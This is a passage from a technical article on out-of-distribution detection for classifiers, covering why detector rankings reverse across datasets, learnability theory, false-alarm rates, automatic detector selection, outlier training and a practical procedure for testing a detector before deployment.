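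Choosing the right feature requires knowing what the OOD data look like. If a second OOD dataset is shifted on a different feature, the detector that did well on the first dataset has an AUROC of 50% on the second, and the detector that uses all the features beats it.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a real network. With one vision transformer, the 32 components that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD (photographs of classes outside ImageNet-1K) made detection considerably worse on the Textures and iNaturalist datasets. This is the most direct evidence so far for why results depend on the dataset. The best way to measure distance differs from one OOD dataset to another, but a detector that uses only ID data needs a measure chosen in advance.

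Detectors based on confidence have a different weakness, because uncertainty about an input's class differs from uncertainty about whether the input is ID. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier may reasonably be uncertain about the label even though the photograph is ID. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 60%. The opposite error occurs with the striped patterns in Textures. The classifier was as confident about these as about ID images, and the detectors did no better than chance.

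Krumpl and colleagues found the same weakness in MSP. Its AUROC was 90.7% for separating correctly classified ID images from OOD images, but 67.7% when the ID images were misclassified ones. KNN's AUROC fell less, from 89.1% to 84.0%, and GRAM's barely differed between the two groups.

A change of dataset can therefore affect the two kinds of detector differently. More ambiguous ID images hurt MSP in particular, while the Mahalanobis detector does worse when the OOD dataset differs from the ID data in only a few features. This could plausibly explain the reversals, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it predicts which detector will perform better on a given dataset pair.

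The experiment with principal components also supports the 2021 paper's claim that OOD data is defined too broadly for any one detector. But Li and colleagues doubt that the 2021 paper's remedy, narrower problems, would be enough, because a classifier trained only on ID classes may never learn the features needed to detect OOD data.

### What theory adds

Theorists have asked whether any detector that learns only from ID data can be reliable. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) formalised the problem and proved that detection can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened one of these results and identified assumptions under which detection becomes possible.

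In this theory, a domain is a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD, and a domain space is the collection of domains that might occur. The learning algorithm knows the domain space but not which domain it faces, and it receives only ID examples. If a fraction α of the test inputs are OOD, the risk of a detector h is

R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where R_in is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags and R_out is the share of OOD inputs that it misses.

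Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough for every domain in the space. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always reaches the desired accuracy and confidence given enough examples, but the number needed depends on the domain and has no common limit.

Perfect detection is impossible if ID and OOD inputs can be identical, and keeping the two regions separate doesn't solve the problem. Fang and colleagues proved that separation does not guarantee uniform learnability when the algorithm must choose from a limited class of detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that it does not guarantee even non-uniform learnability, however wide the choice of detectors. A finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and it is impossible to tell from the examples whether a gap belongs to the ID or OOD region.

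Garov and Chaudhuri's "no free lunch" theorem applies to very flexible domain spaces. Three photographs can be labeled ID or OOD in eight ways, and a domain space "shatters" them if it contains a matching domain for each labeling. Under the theorem, uniform learning is impossible if the domain space shatters arbitrarily large sets of inputs and also allows any distribution of probability within the ID and OOD regions. In such a space, the ID inputs already seen give too little information about which other inputs are ID.

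The outlook improves with further assumptions. In the table, "bounded" means that the ID region's diameter is below a fixed limit in every domain.

| Assumption about the ID and OOD regions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if bounded |
| They do not overlap, and the ID or the OOD probability density varies smoothly (is Hölder continuous) | Yes | Yes, if bounded |
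| They do not overlap, and the ID region is convex (has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| They do not overlap, the ID region is convex, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if bounded |

If a gap of more than τ separates every OOD input from the ID region, any input within τ of a training example must be ID. A detector that accepts only those inputs never misses an OOD input, and it wrongly flags fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill the region. This detector is a version of the nearest-neighbour rule that failed on one of the 2021 study's toy datasets, where the training points were far apart compared with the gap.

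Filling the region can take an impractical number of examples. Suppose each of 512 features is divided into two intervals, and a training example covers only its own combination of intervals. Covering every combination would then take at least 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, examples. Real data may occupy very few of these combinations, but that is a further assumption.

These theorems are about learnability. They establish that a guarantee requires some assumption about the ID and OOD data, but they do not predict which rankings will reverse. One detector could win on all 16 of the 2021 pairs and still have no guarantee of working on another. Two detectors could also swap places on a learnable problem if neither uses the right algorithm or they have too few examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable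 properties, but they leave that question to future research.

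## What does this mean for detecting distribution shift in a deployed system?

Anyone who deploys a classifier has to choose a detector before knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. A benchmark ranking is useful evidence only if the benchmark resembles the deployed system in its distribution shifts, network and amount of training data. A hospital that trains a classifier on 5,000 skin photographs can't assume that the best detector on ImageNet will also be the best for its classifier.

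### False alarms and missed inputs

When OOD inputs are rare, even a good detector can raise many more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, and its detector's threshold is set to catch 95 of those. When Tajwar and colleagues used SVHN as ID and CelebA as OOD, the Mahalanobis detector had an FNR@95 of 9.9%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 980 of the 9,900 ID inputs, and only one flag in 11 would be correct. On a much harder pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, MSP had an FNR@95 of 64.5%. It would raise about 6,390 false alarms, and only one flag in 68 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, FNR@95 would have to be below 1%.

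Some of these false alarms could still be useful, because an operator may want to review familiar images that the classifier got wrong. The CIFAR-100 classifier misclassified about 21% of its test images, or roughly 2,050 out of 9,900. But even if MSP flagged all of them, more than 4,300 false alarms would be for images the classifier had labelled correctly.

The operator also needs OOD samples to set this threshold, because it is the point at which the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. A threshold based on ID data alone might flag 5% of ID inputs, which would mean 495 false alarms in the example, but the number of OOD inputs it catches would then depend on the shift. Li and colleagues measured this with ImageNet as the ID dataset. MSP on a 50-layer ResNet missed 77% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, 70% in iNaturalist and 66% in Textures. A much larger vision transformer, pretrained on internet-scale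 data, reduced these figures to 56%, 45% and 48%.

A detector that is too weak to judge single inputs may still reveal a change in the whole stream. If the threshold is set to flag 5% of in-distribution inputs, a stream of 10,000 with no OOD inputs will produce about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of about 22 if the inputs are independent. If 100 of the inputs are OOD and the detector catches 60 of them, the expected total rises to 555, which is 2.5 standard deviations higher and would probably stand out. If it catches only 23, as MSP would with the ResNet and ImageNet-OOD, the expected total is 518, which is within ordinary variation. A harmless change, such as a new camera, could also raise the total, so someone would still have to look at the flagged inputs.

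### Choosing a detector automatically

If the best detector depends on the data, perhaps software can learn which one to use. In *MetaOOD*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran 11 detectors on pairs of benchmark datasets and recorded their AUROCs. They wrote a short description of each dataset and each detector, and used a language model to convert the descriptions into lists of numbers. They then trained a model built from decision trees to predict a detector's performance from those numbers. For a new dataset pair, MetaOOD picks the detector with the highest predicted performance.

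On 24 test pairs, MetaOOD's choices ranked better on average than those of 11 alternatives. One alternative was to always use the detector with the best average on the earlier pairs. MetaOOD's improvement over this fixed choice was fairly consistent (Wilcoxon test, p = 0.018), but the test doesn't measure how large it was.

Qin and colleagues list AUROCs for every detector, so we can calculate the most that automatic selection could gain. The best single detector overall was Openmax, which measures how far an input's logits lie from the centre of each class. With CIFAR-100 or ImageNet as the ID dataset, choosing the best detector for each of five large OOD datasets in the test data would improve on Openmax by only 0.9 points on average. With Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), the gain would be 7.5 points, because the Mahalanobis detector scored above 99% on all five. The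 same detector scored only 61.2% with ImageNet as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, where Openmax scored 93.7%. Automatic selection may therefore be most valuable when the ID data are unusual, though a single dataset is little evidence for this.

GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose chatbot model, ranked among the top three selection methods. Given the descriptions, it chose Openmax every time.

MetaOOD's more basic limitation is that it needs a description of the OOD data. In the experiment, the description stated, for example, that a dataset contained photographs of particular birds, aircraft and cars. An operator doesn't know in advance what the OOD data will contain. They could describe several plausible shifts and check whether the recommendation changes, but this won't cover a shift they haven't thought of.

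*M3OOD* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to video. It calculates its numbers from the videos themselves, including an unlabelled test set that mixes ID and OOD videos. An operator could therefore use it only after some OOD inputs had arrived, and if these made up 1% of the data, they might barely affect the numbers.

The ranking also reversed sharply on video. When the ID and OOD videos were different classes from the same dataset, the Mahalanobis detector beat MSP on UCF101 (97.1% against 95.7%) but scored far below chance on Kinetics-600 (35.8% against 76.2%).

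M3OOD chose among nine detectors on 12 test pairs and did better than the fixed choice (p = 0.031). It wasn't significantly better than two other selectors, one of which just uses the detector that did best on the most similar earlier dataset. The potential gain was again small, because ViM, a detector that combines features with logits, averaged only 1.4 points below the best detector for each pair. However, nobody could have known beforehand to pick ViM.

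### Combining detectors

Another way to avoid choosing a single detector is to combine several. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis and MSP scores on a common scale and added them together. On Textures, the sum beat both detectors for some networks, so the two must sometimes make different mistakes. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, the sum had no clear advantage. ViM also did not consistently beat the two simpler detectors.

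Adding more detectors doesn't solve the problem. In both selection studies, averaging the scores of all the detectors gave significantly worse results than choosing one with MetaOOD or M3OOD. Qin and colleagues suggest that detectors with consistently poor results make the average worse. Combining detectors also can't help with an input that all of them score as in-distribution.

### Training on outliers

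The detectors discussed so far leave the classifier unchanged. Outlier exposure instead trains it on additional images that belong to none of its classes. For these outliers, the training target is a uniform distribution u, which gives every class the same probability. The loss is

L = E_ID[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_outlier[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

where ℓ is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), y is the correct class of an ID image x, and α sets the weight given to the outliers x′.

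Li and colleagues tried this on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.5. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that looks very different from ordinary photographs. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on covariate shifts, which included blurred and noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and pictures of the same classes from other sources. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to teaching the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images. If an operator expects both new classes and new cameras, this training may therefore improve detection of the new classes but reduce accuracy on images from the new cameras.

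A classifier can also learn outliers as an extra "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as "other", but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class worked only when the test images resembled the training outliers.

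### Matching the detector to the network

Krumpl and colleagues recommend choosing a detector based on how the classifier was trained. They consider the top detectors on established benchmarks generally reliable for a network with standard training. For one trained with heavy data augmentation or other modern techniques, they recommend more stable detectors, such as KNN, GRAM and the modified Mahalanobis detector. Their measurements on ResNet-50s support this. GRAM's AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower across the training methods than on the standard network. They tested vision transformers only in a preliminary experiment, which agreed with the main findings.

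The choice of software matters too. In OpenOOD v1.5, KNN averaged 90.2% on three far-OOD datasets with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. In the MetaOOD results, it averaged 59.4% on the same three datasets. The two studies used different software libraries and may have used different networks, so the cause of the gap isn't clear. But an operator who chose KNN for its OpenOOD score and then installed another library's version could get a detector little better than chance.

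### Does a narrower problem help?

Shah's *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) partly tests the 2021 paper's advice to narrow the problem. It covers a single practical task, identifying diseases in photographs of apple leaves. The dataset has 15,675 images in five classes, four for diseases and one for healthy leaves. Shah trained an 18-layer ResNet, already pretrained on ImageNet, on the leaves and tested it with three OOD datasets of cars, textures and flowers.

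Four of the methods also used 1,600 outlier images from ImageNet-O, a collection of images selected because ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify them with high confidence. None of the three test datasets appeared in training. Energy fine-tuning trains the network to give leaves low energy and outliers high energy, where energy is the negative of the energy score. WOODS learns from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, which a deployed system might collect. The table gives the AUROC (%).

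| Method | Outliers in training? | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy score without retraining | No | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | No | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| WOODS | Yes, unlabelled | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| "Other" class | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

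Shah names energy fine-tuning as the best practical method, although adding an "other" class performs best on all three datasets. Shah sets the "other" class aside because it needs labelled OOD images during training, which leaves energy fine-tuning in the lead on all three. But energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also marked as OOD, so the exclusion is hard to justify.

In either case one method leads on every OOD dataset, which fits the 2021 advice, but narrowing the problem may not be the reason. The leading methods learned from outliers, whereas the detectors in the main 2021 comparison did not. Shah didn't test ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector, so the study doesn't show whether their reversals would disappear. Some smaller reversals remained. For example, WOODS beat the separate outputs on cars and textures but lost to them on flowers.

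The near-perfect result for the "other" class seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' experiment, which used only two classes of outlier. A likely explanation is that apple leaves look much alike, so 1,600 varied photographs are enough to teach a network to tell a leaf from almost anything else. However, Shah's test contains no leaves from other crops and no unknown leaf disease. A grower would most need to catch those inputs, and outliers from ImageNet-O would probably help least with them.

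The results also come from single training runs, and one of the baselines is doubtful. Shah gives MSP's AUROC on flowers as 41.5% in the results table but 58% in the text. The two figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if one of the calculations had reversed the direction of the score. The text also reports a distance detector on the same unmodified network, which compares an image with its five nearest neighbours in the training data. Its AUROC on flowers was 81%, close to that of outlier exposure, although it used no outliers.

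WOODS comes closest to the operator's situation because it needs no labels, but about half of its unlabelled images were OOD. In a stream with 1% OOD inputs, the same number of images would include only about 30 OOD images. The method was also difficult to train. In early attempts, validation accuracy fell by 20%, which Shah fixed by changing several settings and capping one of the penalties.

Operators in other fields may be able to start from a specialised benchmark, such as *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) for medical images, but such a benchmark can still leave out the shift that matters most, as the apple-leaf study did.

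### Text inputs

Almost all of this evidence comes from images and video. Li and colleagues report one experiment on text, using a version of BART, a language model from 2020, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested four detectors based on the model's logits, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ID examples.

When the OOD data were sentences taken from image captions, the detectors missed 95.0% to 95.7% of them, which is no better than guessing, since a guess would miss 95%. When the OOD data were questions and sentences based on Wikipedia, they missed 83% to 88%. The result on captions may matter less, because the caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data. The change is a covariate shift, and the model may still answer correctly.

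This is weak evidence about current language models. It covers one old classifier and no distance-based detectors, so it can't show whether the rankings reverse on text. A chatbot also writes open-ended answers instead of choosing from fixed labels, and it was trained on such varied text that the boundary between ID and OOD is hard to define.

### Three different aims

Operators may want a detector to notice unfamiliar inputs, to predict the classifier's errors, or to keep the system accurate when conditions change. A method that works for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

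Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three detectors separate correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones. MSP had an AUROC of 84.8%, KNN 63.2% and GRAM 50.0%, which is chance. Yet GRAM was among the best detectors of OOD inputs. Its insensitivity to ordinary errors helps when looking for new diseases, since it avoids flagging a difficult case of eczema as an unknown condition, but is a serious weakness if a doctor needs to see every doubtful diagnosis. MSP would then be a better choice or a useful addition.

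Keeping the classifier accurate is a separate goal. A clinic that buys a new camera wants its classifier to keep working, and flagging every new photograph would make the system useless. Li and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to such changes, so a network's predictions are a poor signal of them. The direct way to check whether the classifier is still accurate is to test it on labelled photographs from the new camera.

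None of these methods checks whether a system is pursuing the right goal. Suppose a robot learns to carry parcels to a loading dock that is always beside a green door. It may have learned to go to the green door rather than the dock, and its behavior in training would be the same either way. If the company moves the dock to the other end of the warehouse, the robot may keep taking parcels to the green door. Its camera images still resemble those from training and its confidence may be high, so a detector based on features or confidence might not flag a problem. The company would have to check where the parcels end up to discover the fault.

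### Testing a detector before relying on it

The evidence suggests the following procedure.

1. Decide which of the three aims matters, what will happen to a flagged input, and how many false alarms the reviewers can handle.
2. Collect several sets of plausible OOD inputs. At least one should closely resemble the ID data, such as a rare disease left out of training. Use some sets for tuning and keep the others for the final test. If conditions may change, also collect labelled examples of familiar classes under new conditions.
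3. Test a few detectors of different kinds on the exact network and software that the system will use. MSP, a distance detector and GRAM are reasonable candidates. Repeat the test after retraining the network.
4. Set the threshold on fresh ID data so that the number of false alarms is affordable. Then count the missed inputs in each OOD set separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
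5. Prefer a detector whose worst result is acceptable, and ignore differences no larger than those between training runs. If the detector requires outlier training, check the classifier's accuracy under the new conditions as well.
6. After deployment, review a random sample of the inputs that the detector did not flag. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector misses three quarters of them, a sample of 300 will contain two or three on average.
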